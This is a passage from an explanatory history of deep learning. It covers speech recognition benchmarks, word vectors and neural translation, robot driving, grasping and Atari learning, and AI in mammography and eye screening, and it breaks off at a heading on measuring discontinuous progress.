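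To support its claim that its system matched human transcribers, Microsoft needed a reliable human error rate. Researchers had long cited 4 percent, but Microsoft traced this number to a "personal communication" with no clear source. It therefore had professional transcribers transcribe the recordings used to test its system. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that they got 5.9 percent of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system got 5.8 and 11.0 percent wrong.

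IBM disputed this within months. It measured human error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported record error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 percent for IBM's system but said that it had not reached human performance. By IBM's measure, the best machine was close to people on Switchboard but made about 50 percent more errors than they did on CallHome. Microsoft's researchers accepted in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) that human error on this task is a "moving target".

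Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was one word in a thousand, much smaller than the difference between the two companies' transcribers. The result shows that a machine could match some professional transcribers on these recordings, but not that it could match careful ones. The sample was also narrow. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) points out that the test had only 40 conversations, all between native English speakers, and that recognisers still worked only "for some people, most of the time".

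The objection based on IBM's human scores weakened as systems improved. By 2021, error rates on two of the most common benchmarks were below those of professional transcribers, according to *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021). The objection about the narrow range of recordings has lasted longer. Canary-Qwen, a speech model Nvidia released in 2025, gets about 1.6 percent of words wrong when people read books aloud clearly, but about 10 percent wrong in recordings of meetings, where people interrupt and talk over one another.

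## What changed in language understanding?

Deep learning reached language processing later than vision and speech, and at first changed it less. In 2013 researchers found a way to learn useful representations of single words with little computation. It took another year or two for neural networks to compete with good older systems at handling whole sentences.

### Statistics in the 1990s

By 1993 language researchers were replacing hand-written grammars with statistics from text. Marcus described an experiment on simple questions about a city, such as "Where is the closest library to MIT". A plain grammar with a probability for each rule analysed about 35 percent of the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to about 50 percent when each rule's probability depended on the rule above it in the sentence's structure, and to 87.5 percent when it also depended on the likely parts of speech of the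 next few words.

Some of this work already dealt with meaning. Kenneth Church and his colleagues took 25 million combinations of subject, verb and object from news reports and scored each pair of verb and noun:

score = log [P(verb and noun together) / (P(verb) × P(noun))]

The score is zero if two words occur together only as often as chance predicts. High scores linked "food" with "hoard", "eat" and "go without", and "water" with "conserve", "boil", "ration" and "pollute". The program had learned something about "food" and "water" purely from the words that occur with them.

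Narrow systems were improving quickly too. *The Roles of Language Processing in a Spoken Language Interface*, a report on the discussion after two colloquium talks, describes programs that answered spoken questions about flights. The best one understood almost 90 percent of the questions that could be scored, and error rates had fallen by two thirds in under two years. But only about two thirds of what people said could be scored, and the programs relied heavily on rules specific to air travel.

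Researchers trying to predict the next word found it hard to beat n-gram models, which simply count how often short sequences of words occur. These models were still strong rivals in 2013, by which time researchers could train them on trillions of words.

### Learning a word from its neighbours

An n-gram model treats each word as a separate symbol. If "cat" is word 4,271 in the vocabulary and "dog" is word 9,016, the numbers don't show that the two are alike, so what the model learns about cats doesn't help it with dogs. A word vector replaces each word's number with a list of several hundred numbers, and similar words get similar lists. The idea dates from the 1980s, and in 2003 Bengio's group published a neural network that used it, but such networks were slow to train.

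Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, made training much faster by removing the hidden layer, where most of the calculation took place. Their best-known method, called skip-gram, starts with random vectors and reads through ordinary text. It uses each word to predict the words near it:

P(neighbour o, given word c) = e^(uₒ·v꜀) / Σ e^(u·v꜀)

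Here v꜀ is the vector of the given word. Every word also has a second vector, u, which is used when it appears as a neighbour. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors to make the real neighbours more probable. "King" and "queen" both occur near "throne" and "crown", so their vectors become similar, even though the program is given no definitions.

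The sum is expensive, because a vocabulary may contain a million words. Later that year, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, avoided it by having the program only tell each real neighbour apart from between two and 20 randomly chosen words. They also skipped most occurrences of very common words, which say little about their neighbours. A word that makes up a fraction f of the text was skipped with probability

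1 − √(0.00001 / f)

If "the" makes up 5 percent of a text, the program skips the word almost 99 percent of the time. On a billion words of news, skipping words this way cut one model's training time from 38 to 14 minutes without making it less accurate. The group released its program, word2vec, so anyone with an ordinary computer could make word vectors or download ready-made ones.

### King, man, woman and queen

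Word vectors became famous because simple arithmetic with them could solve analogies. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose training produced these:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (9, 8) |
| man | (2, 8) |
| woman | (2, 2) |
| queen | (9, 1) |

Then king − man + woman = (9 − 2 + 2, 8 − 8 + 2) = (9, 2). The closest word is "queen". In this example the first number represents royalty and the second maleness, but real vectors usually spread such qualities over many numbers.

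The January paper tested this on 19,544 questions, some about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and some about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to what?). The best skip-gram model, trained on six billion words, got 65.6 percent right. This was a high score because the program had to pick the exact word from a very large vocabulary, and synonyms counted as mistakes. Given that Japan goes with sushi, one model mistakenly matched France with tapas and the USA with pizza.

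Earlier vectors that anyone could download scored at most 24.6 percent, but they came from much less text. A fairer comparison used the same 320 million words and 640 numbers per word for every method:

| Method | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Network with a hidden layer | 23% | 53% |
| Predicting a word from its neighbours | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

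The last two methods have no hidden layer. These simpler networks did better and took far less computation to train, whereas in speech recognition most of the gain had come from adding layers. The recurrent network in the first row had taken about eight weeks to train on one processor.

The analogy test is seriously flawed because its scoring doesn't let the program answer with any of the three words in the question. Suppose the vector for "woman" were (2, 6) instead. The result would be (9, 6), which is much closer to "king" than to "queen". Because "king" is not allowed, the program would still answer "queen" and be marked correct.

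*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) separates three effects that the test mixes together. The first is the regularity the test is supposed to measure, in which the step from France to Paris points the same way as the step from China to Beijing. The second is that countries and cities differ in general, so even the step from France to London points roughly that way. The third is that "China" and "Beijing" already have similar vectors, so a small step from "China" in almost any direction may end up near "Beijing". Word vectors still showed consistent relations once these effects were separated, at least for the relations in a standard test set, but 65.6 percent is a poor measure of how many they contain.

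The same rule caused trouble when people used analogies to look for prejudice. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) reported that the vectors contained the sexist analogy in its title. In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot agree that word vectors contain human biases but think that analogies are probably the wrong way to find them. A program that may not repeat a word from the question can never answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor.

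### From words to sentences

Representing each word as a vector does not capture the order of the words. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) illustrates the problem with two headlines, "Scientist killed by raging virus" and "Virus killed by raging scientist". Adding up the word vectors gives the same total for both.

In 2013 Richard Socher and colleagues at Stanford built a network that combined word vectors step by step, following the grammar of the sentence. For example, it first combined "not" with "good", and then combined the result with the rest of the sentence. Accuracy at classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative rose from about 80 to 85.4 percent. That meant about 27 percent fewer errors, a large gain for language research at the time. But the network also learned from a new collection in which people had rated more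 than 200,000 phrases, so its design accounts for only part of the gain.

Translation was a harder test. The best systems then were phrase-based. They collected pairs of matching phrases from translated documents, estimated how likely each pair was, and searched for a fluent combination. Researchers scored the output with BLEU, which compares it with a human translation:

BLEU = 100 × length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

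Here p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the human version, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The penalty applies only to output that is too short. Suppose the human translator wrote "the cat sat on the mat by the door" and the machine wrote "lay" instead of "sat". The four shares are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, and the score is 66. One wrong word in nine lowers the score by 34 points, so a score of 35 does not mean that the machine got 35 percent of the sentence right.

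*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, September 2014) described a system that translated English into French with two recurrent networks. The first read the English sentence and turned it into a fixed number of values, and the second turned those values into French one word at a time. The system scored 34.8, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. When it instead chose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system, the score rose to 36.5, close to the best earlier result. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* says the network alone matched the best systems of other kinds, which slightly overstates the result.

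Sutskever had also worked on AlexNet, which won its contest by a wide margin. His translation network performed only about as well as a mature technology, but this was still remarkable because a single network had learned the whole task without a table of phrases or any rules of grammar.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed number of values was a bottleneck, since a sentence of 50 words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five. Their network kept a separate vector for each English word. Before producing each French word, it calculated a set of weights that added up to 1 and took a weighted average:

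context = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Each h is the vector for one English word in its place in the sentence, and each a is that word's weight. When translating "the black cat" as "le chat noir", the network might give "black" a weight of 0.9 while producing "noir", even though the two words are in different positions. Researchers call this weighting attention. The network translated about as well as the best phrase-based system.

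### Why language was slower to change

In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), Christopher Manning of Stanford wrote that deep learning had been a modest presence in the field for several years, but that the full force of the "tsunami" hit its main conferences in 2015. He noted that problems such as understanding sentences had not seen the sudden error reductions of 25 or 50 percent that speech and vision had. Most of the gains so far had come from word vectors, which he did not count as deep learning. Manning had worked on the Stanford sentiment network, so he had no obvious reason to play down deep learning's importance.

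One likely reason for the delay is that words are discrete. A slightly brighter pixel is almost the same pixel, and a network can use that similarity from the start. But changing one letter turns "cat" into "car", and a network has to learn from scratch which words are alike. Rare words make this harder. In one balanced collection of a million words of American English, about half of the 67,000 different words appeared only once.

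The existing language systems were also strong. Vision researchers in 2012 were still designing most of their features by hand, while language researchers had been training systems on large amounts of text for 20 years, so they had already made some of the gains that come from replacing rules with data.

The third reason is that labelled data was scarce. In 1993 the Penn Treebank, a standard collection for learning grammar, had 4.5 million words labelled by part of speech, and only about two thirds of them were also labelled with sentence structure. Experts had to check all the labels by hand. Labelling a photograph "strawberry" takes far less skill than marking the structure of a newspaper sentence, so nobody could easily build a grammar dataset as large as ImageNet. Translation had more data because people translate documents anyway, which may be why it was one of the first sentence-level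 tasks to change.

### Did machines understand language in 2013?

In the October paper, Mikolov and colleagues reported that adding the word vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" gave a result close to "Hanoi". They thought such sums suggested "a non-obvious degree of language understanding". *Technological Evolution and Research Trends of Intelligent Question-Answering Systems in Healthcare*, a much later review, calls word2vec a milestone in natural language understanding.

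But the same October paper points out that word vectors ignore word order and can't represent idioms. The meaning of "Air Canada", for example, is not a combination of the meanings of "air" and "Canada". The researchers therefore treated common phrases as single words, which works for airline names but not for sentences that nobody has written before. Each word also had only one vector, even if it had several meanings, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a business that lends money.

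The January paper includes a more direct test, in which a program chose the missing word in each of 1,040 sentences from five options. Guessing would get 20 percent right. Skip-gram got 48 percent, an older statistical method got 49 percent, and recurrent networks got 55.4 percent. Combining skip-gram with those networks set a record of 58.9 percent. The vectors clearly contained useful information, but on their own they were not very good for choosing missing words.

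Part of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". *The Singleton Fallacy* objects that critics of language models often use the word without defining it, but credits one group with clearly defining it as working out what a speaker intends from what the speaker says. By that standard, a method that can't tell whether the scientist or the virus did the killing does not understand the headline. The 2013 advance was a much better way to represent words, which other programs could then use.

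### From translation to large language models

Recurrent networks read one word at a time, so they cannot process the hundredth word until they have processed the first 99. In 2017 a group at Google removed this restriction with a design called the transformer. It uses attention to connect every word directly to the others, and in training a GPU can process all the words at once. A text of 1,000 words involves about a million comparisons, but GPUs do these simple calculations quickly.

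In 2018 OpenAI and Google trained transformers on large amounts of unlabelled text and then fine-tuned them on small labelled collections, much as vision researchers had done with networks trained on ImageNet. The first stage needed no labels because the words to be predicted were already in the text. OpenAI's network predicted the next word, and Google's filled in missing ones. Skip-gram had used a simpler form of this method. Training on unlabelled text removed most of the shortage of labelled data, since almost any text could be used.

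Large language models are bigger versions of these networks. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the general public in late 2022. By late 2026 the best models could hold long conversations, write large programs and prove new mathematical theorems.

In 2015 Manning thought that the really dramatic gains might be possible only in tasks like speech and vision, where the input is a physical signal. He did not rule out larger gains in language, and he disagreed with Michael Jordan, a more sceptical colleague. In 2014 Jordan had doubted that the way forward in language was to combine huge amounts of data with "black-box learning architectures", which is roughly how large language models work.

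## Did robotics and medical imaging change at the same time?

Deep learning produced notable results in both robotics and medical imaging in 2013, but neither field changed as quickly as image or speech recognition. In 2015, robots that had to walk, open doors and climb stairs still ran mostly on hand-written programs. In medicine, deep networks did well in research tests years before hospitals used them widely. The best-known forecast about them was badly wrong about the future of radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans.

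### A neural network that steered a van

Robotics had an impressive neural network long before 2013. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described one that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 1,217 inputs were a 30 by 32 pixel camera picture, an 8 by 32 picture of distances from a laser scanner, and one number for whether the road had just looked lighter or darker than its surroundings. With 29 units in the middle and 46 outputs, the network had about 36,600 weights.

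Forty-five of the outputs stood for steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van followed the one with the highest value. In training, the ideal output was 1.00 for the correct direction, 0.89 for the directions on either side of it, then 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for those further out. A slightly wrong direction therefore counted as a smaller error than a very wrong one.

Collecting pictures of real roads in all conditions was too difficult, so Pomerleau wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial ones. After half an hour of training on these pictures by backpropagation, a network drove the van along 400 metres of wooded path at half a metre per second, which is slower than walking. A conventional vision program at Carnegie Mellon drove the same path twice as fast, on a faster computer, but the university's researchers had needed many months of development and tuning to get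 similar performance with conventional methods.

Pomerleau also wanted to train the network on real roads while a person drove, but he foresaw that good drivers, who stay in the middle of the lane, would give it few examples of how to get back there after a mistake. He later solved this by shifting the camera pictures sideways, as if the van had drifted, and calculating the right steering for each one. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990), he reported that the network could learn to drive from less than five minutes of human driving. It eventually drove on real highways in light traffic at 55 miles per hour, according to VisionBib's *CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC*.

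But the most famous American drive of the period used RALPH, the program that replaced ALVINN. Crowe and Jochem (2015) recall in *Back to the Future* that by late 1994 Pomerleau had taken the ALVINN network about as far as it could go. He abandoned it and spent a few months writing RALPH. Pomerleau (1995) explains in *RALPH* that the new program followed steps he had designed himself. It sampled the picture, worked out how sharply the road curved, and then how far the vehicle was from the centre of the lane.

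In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, then a doctoral student, crossed the United States in a minivan that RALPH steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles. That November a German research car drove more than 1,600 kilometres on a trip from Munich to Odense in Denmark. It controlled its speed as well as its steering and reached 180 kilometres per hour. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, it found its way by extracting edges from black-and-white pictures and drove at most about 160 kilometres without human intervention.

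The American figure comes to 98 percent, but a person still had to steer for about one mile in every 55, and a driverless car has no one to take over. Pomerleau says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) that his team expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years and to arrive gradually. This forecast was fairly good, since driverless taxis opened to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 25 years after the trip.

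### Grasping objects and playing Atari

Deep learning entered robotics in 2013 through a problem that was mostly about vision. In *Deep Learning for Detecting Robotic Grasps*, Lenz, Lee and Saxena (2013) trained networks to find the best place for a robot to grip an unfamiliar object. Their system used a camera that recorded colour and distance. It described each possible grasp as a rectangle in the image, with five numbers for its position, width, height and angle.

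Scoring every possible rectangle with a large network took almost 25 seconds per picture. The researchers had a small network score them all first and pass only the best ones to the large network. This cut the time to 13.5 seconds and slightly improved the results. On objects that were not in its training pictures, the system's first choice was a good grasp 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for an earlier system with hand-designed features.

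A later version of the paper added tests on two real robots, each of which made 100 attempts to pick up 30 household objects. One robot lifted the object and held it for a second in 84 attempts, and the other did so in 89. A simple rule that placed the gripper across the object's centre worked only 31 percent of the time in a smaller test. These success rates leave out five other objects, including a hammer and a bicycle lock, that the robots couldn't lift even when a person chose the grasp.

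Neither robot ever picked up a martini glass, because its shiny surface gave the camera no distance readings. A white cereal box also caused trouble. Every training picture had a white background, so the network had learned to associate white areas at the edges of the gripper with good grasps. The network learned only to choose a grasp, and conventional software moved the arm. Other researchers soon adapted AlexNet to the same task and got faster and more accurate results, according to *Classification based Grasp Detection using Spatial Transformer Network* (2018).

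In December 2013 a group at DeepMind, a small London company, went further and trained a network to choose actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied this approach to seven video games from the 1970s and 1980s. The network received only the pixels on the screen, the changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible joystick actions.

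In reinforcement learning, nobody labels the right action. The program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow, which may come thousands of steps later. DeepMind's network estimated the total future reward for each action, and training moved each estimate towards

target = reward now + γ × (highest estimate for any action on the next screen)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose moving left scores nothing now but leads to a screen where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.99, the target for moving left is 9.9. If the network's estimate for moving left was 7, training raises it a little. In this way, the value of a reward gradually spreads back to the actions that led to it.

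The training targets depend on the network's own estimates, so errors can reinforce one another. In the early 1990s, the program TD-Gammon learned to play backgammon extremely well with a small neural network, but similar attempts at chess and Go did much worse. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Others showed that this kind of learning could become unstable with neural networks, and most of the field returned to simpler linear methods.

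DeepMind's main remedy was to store the last million frames of play and train on random samples from them. Successive screens are almost identical, so training on them in order would have biased the network towards whatever was happening at that moment. The network was small, with about 680,000 weights, roughly 1 percent of AlexNet's total. It took in four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels.

The table compares its average scores with those of the better of two earlier learning programs and of a human expert:

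| Game | Best earlier program | DeepMind's network | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

Mnih and colleagues claim that their network beat every earlier method on six of the seven games, although their table shows it beating all but one of those methods on all seven. The exception is an evolutionary method that scored 1,720 in its best game of Space Invaders, while the network's best score was 1,075. That method used a hand-designed detector to find the objects on the screen.

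The network beat the human expert's score on three games, but the expert was one person with only about two hours of practice on each game. In Seaquest, the network scored only 6 percent as much as the person. It did worst in games that need a long-term strategy. More importantly, the same network design worked on every game with almost identical settings, and no one designed features for any of them. By 2020 a later system had succeeded in 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

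### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In the same month as the Atari paper, 16 robots competed in Florida in trials for a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The robots had to do tasks that might be useful after a disaster, such as opening doors, turning valves and using power tools. Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios* reports that the fourth-placed team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used "assisted perception and assisted planning", meaning that people helped the robot interpret its surroundings and plan its movements.

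At the finals in June 2015, the robots had an hour to complete eight tasks. Three teams completed all eight, and the winner, South Korea's KAIST, took 44 minutes, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). But the public mostly remembered the robots falling, and one video of the falls got 1.4 million views in a month. Knight's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (2015) describes some of the world's most advanced rescue robots failing to manage a doorknob.

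Learning from examples played only a small part in this. Human operators chose the tasks and often the exact grasps and footsteps. The software then calculated the movements from equations for the robot's joints, weight and balance. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. The winning team had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimetres.

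Not all of these failures were due to the lack of learning. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error. Motors overheated, several teams had undetected software bugs, and the researchers' own robot typically broke down after hours or days. A neural network would not have fixed an overheating motor, but it might have helped with the drill bit, because a system trained on many drills would have had to handle bits of different lengths.

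### Why control was slower to change

Robotics had no equivalent of ImageNet. The internet already contained millions of photographs, but almost no recordings of robots doing things. *Accelerating Grasp Exploration by Leveraging Learned Priors* (2020) cites a study titled "Learning to grasp from 50k tries and 700 robot hours", which works out to about 50 seconds per try. At that speed, one robot would have to work non-stop for almost two years to make as many attempts as AlexNet had training pictures.

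Video games avoid this problem. DeepMind's network trained on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play, but a computer can run the game faster than normal and restart it after every failure. The program chose all its actions at random at first and still chose one in ten at random at the end of training. A van on a highway or a heavy robot arm near people can't learn this way.

Mistakes also matter more in control than in perception, which helps explain why Moravec's paradox remained strong for movement while it was weakening for vision. If a program mislabels one photograph, the next photograph is unaffected. But if a robot makes a mistake, it ends up in a new situation that its training examples may not cover, as Pomerleau had noticed in 1989. Even when mistakes don't lead to further mistakes, they add up. An image classifier with 95 percent accuracy would have easily won the ImageNet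 contest in 2013, but a robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step job without errors only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰).

From about 2023, researchers used vision-language-action models to reduce the number of robot recordings they needed. Such a model starts as a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the internet. Engineers then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, until it can turn camera pictures and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" into movements. It has already learned a lot about plates and sinks, so it needs the recordings mainly to learn how to move.

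In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented such a model, π0.5, which controlled robots as they cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. It learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks and from much more data of other kinds. In November 2025 robots controlled by a successor model made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The successor's training included the robots' own attempts and human corrections of their mistakes, which gave it examples of how to recover. These robots could do far more kinds of work than the grasping robots of 2013, but they arrived more than a decade later.

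### Computer aids for reading mammograms

Researchers also used neural networks in medical imaging well before deep learning. In 1993 a group at the University of Chicago trained a small network to tell harmless lumps from cancerous ones in mammograms (breast X-rays). The network did better than the average radiologist in their test, but radiologists first had to examine each image and supply 14 measurements. A group at Georgetown University used small convolutional networks to look for nodules in chest X-rays.

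The first commercial product followed in June 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, which marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* notes that it had a built-in neural network. Studies before the approval suggested that radiologists using it would find almost 88 out of every 100 cancers instead of about 80, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*.

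Few clinics used such aids until 2002, when Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for them. Radiologists used an aid to read under 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001 and 74 percent of those in Medicare by 2008. The annual cost passed $400 million.

At seven American clinics that introduced ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, specificity, the share of healthy cases that radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and biopsies became almost 20 percent more common. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists flagged, rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but there were so few cancers that this could easily have been chance. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a later review, describes how results like these replaced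 the early enthusiasm with doubt.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the aid and 87.3 percent without it, while specificity was 91.6 percent with it and 91.4 percent without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the system did not change the results. The study therefore answered the possible objection that the earlier radiologists were new to the system and used old film mammograms.

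The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without an aid had a sensitivity of 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. Perhaps they paid less attention to places the computer had not marked. But Lehman and colleagues warn against relying too much on this result, because it comes from only part of their data.

False alarms help explain why the early promise disappeared. Even by the most optimistic estimate, the computer would help find one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, while also marking 2,000 to 4,000 harmless places. Radiologists had to dismiss almost every mark, so they could easily dismiss one that showed a real cancer. The early studies had mostly tested whether the computer could mark cancers in selected mammograms, rather than whether it would help a doctor.

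The aids did better as a replacement for a second reader. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram. The randomised trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) involved 31,057 women and compared this practice with one reader using a computer. Two readers found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with the computer found 198 but called back slightly more women for further tests. Replacing the second reader mattered less in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

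### Dividing cells and diabetic eyes

Deep learning first did well in a medical imaging contest at about the same time as AlexNet. Pathologists count the dividing cells in samples of breast tumours because more of them usually means a more aggressive cancer, but these cells are easy to confuse with others. A 2012 contest to find them supplied 35 microscope pictures for training and 15 for testing. Dan Cireşan's group, which had already won the traffic-sign contest, won this one with deep learning and described its entry in 2013.

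Its convolutional networks looked at a square of 101 by 101 pixels and estimated the probability that the middle pixel belonged to a dividing cell. They repeated this across the whole picture. Of the 100 dividing cells in the test pictures, they found 70 and raised only 9 false alarms. The contest combined the two kinds of error in a single score:

F1 = 2 × correct finds / (2 × correct finds + false alarms + missed cells)

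This gives a score of 140 / (140 + 9 + 30) = 0.78, compared with 0.72 for the runner-up. The lead was clear, but the test was easy in one respect, because the training and test pictures came from the same five tissue slides. When a second contest in 2013 used different patients for training and testing, the group won again but scored only 0.61. Deep learning was the best available method, but it still missed almost 40 percent of the dividing cells.

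A much larger result came in late 2016, when Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a deep network to detect diabetic retinopathy. This disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors catch it early. The network was first trained on ImageNet, then on 128,175 photographs of the inside of the eye, each graded by three to seven eye specialists. The cost of so much expert grading helps explain why this result came four years after AlexNet.

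The researchers tested the network on two separate sets of photographs, using the majority opinion of at least seven specialists as the correct answer. In the larger set, with 9,963 photographs, the network had a sensitivity of 90.3 percent and a specificity of 98.1 percent for disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. Lowering the threshold for a referral raised the sensitivity to 97.5 percent and lowered the specificity to 93.4 percent.

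About 7.8 percent of the usable photographs in that set showed such disease, so in 1,000 photographs the first setting would catch about 70 of the 78 cases and refer about 18 healthy eyes. The second would catch 76 cases but refer 61 healthy eyes. A screening programme with few other chances to catch the disease would probably prefer the second, even though it means more unnecessary appointments.

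These numbers were about as good as those of individual specialists. But the system was harder to use in a busy clinic than on photographs from a database. When Google tried it in Thailand in 2018 and 2019, the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 photographs as too low in quality, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. The FDA approved another company's system for diabetic retinopathy in April 2018. It was the first AI product in any field of medicine that could make a screening decision without a doctor.

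### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Shortly before Google published its eye study, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, were on stage with Hinton and did not object.

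Hinton's reasoning about radiology was understandable, because radiologists work with images and deep networks had gone from winning one photograph contest to dominating image recognition in about a year. But his forecast was much bolder than anything speech researchers had said in the 1990s, and he was not a radiologist.

Ten years later, there are more radiologists than before. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, their number grew by 55 percent between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The US government projects that radiology jobs will grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Employers also don't seem to expect to replace radiologists soon, since the average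 radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans better than radiologists from his advice to stop training radiologists. The employment figures are evidence mainly against the advice. A program could read many kinds of scan better than a person and still leave radiologists with plenty to do, because they also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with earlier ones, talk to other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. Demand for their work has also grown, because the population is ageing and doctors order more scans.

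By the middle of 2025, the FDA had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Most of the radiology devices help with one part of a radiologist's job. For example, a Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

The strongest evidence that the newer systems help patients comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, an AI system estimated the risk, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings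 in the AI group.

Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The final results, published in January 2026, therefore included the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result shows that AI probably saved a lot of work without missing more cancers. The aids of the 2000s never achieved a comparable result in ordinary American clinics.

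Hinton now says that he focused too narrowly on analysing images and was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He has a point about the direction, since MASAI shows that AI can take over a large share of the reading in one kind of screening. But advice to stop training radiologists depends on the timing. Someone who began training in radiology in the United States in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, when hospitals still needed more radiologists. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows several people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

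## How sudden was the advance when measured?

One way to measure suddenness is to ask how many years of ordinary progress arrived at once. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls such a jump a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates it like this:

discontinuity in years = (progress since the last result / earlier progress per year) − years since the last result

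Suppose a machine's record speed rises by 3 kilometres an hour each year and then, two years after the last record, jumps by 60. That is 20 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the two years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 18 years. Because elapsed years are subtracted, a record that stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend doesn't count as a jump.

### The ImageNet calculation

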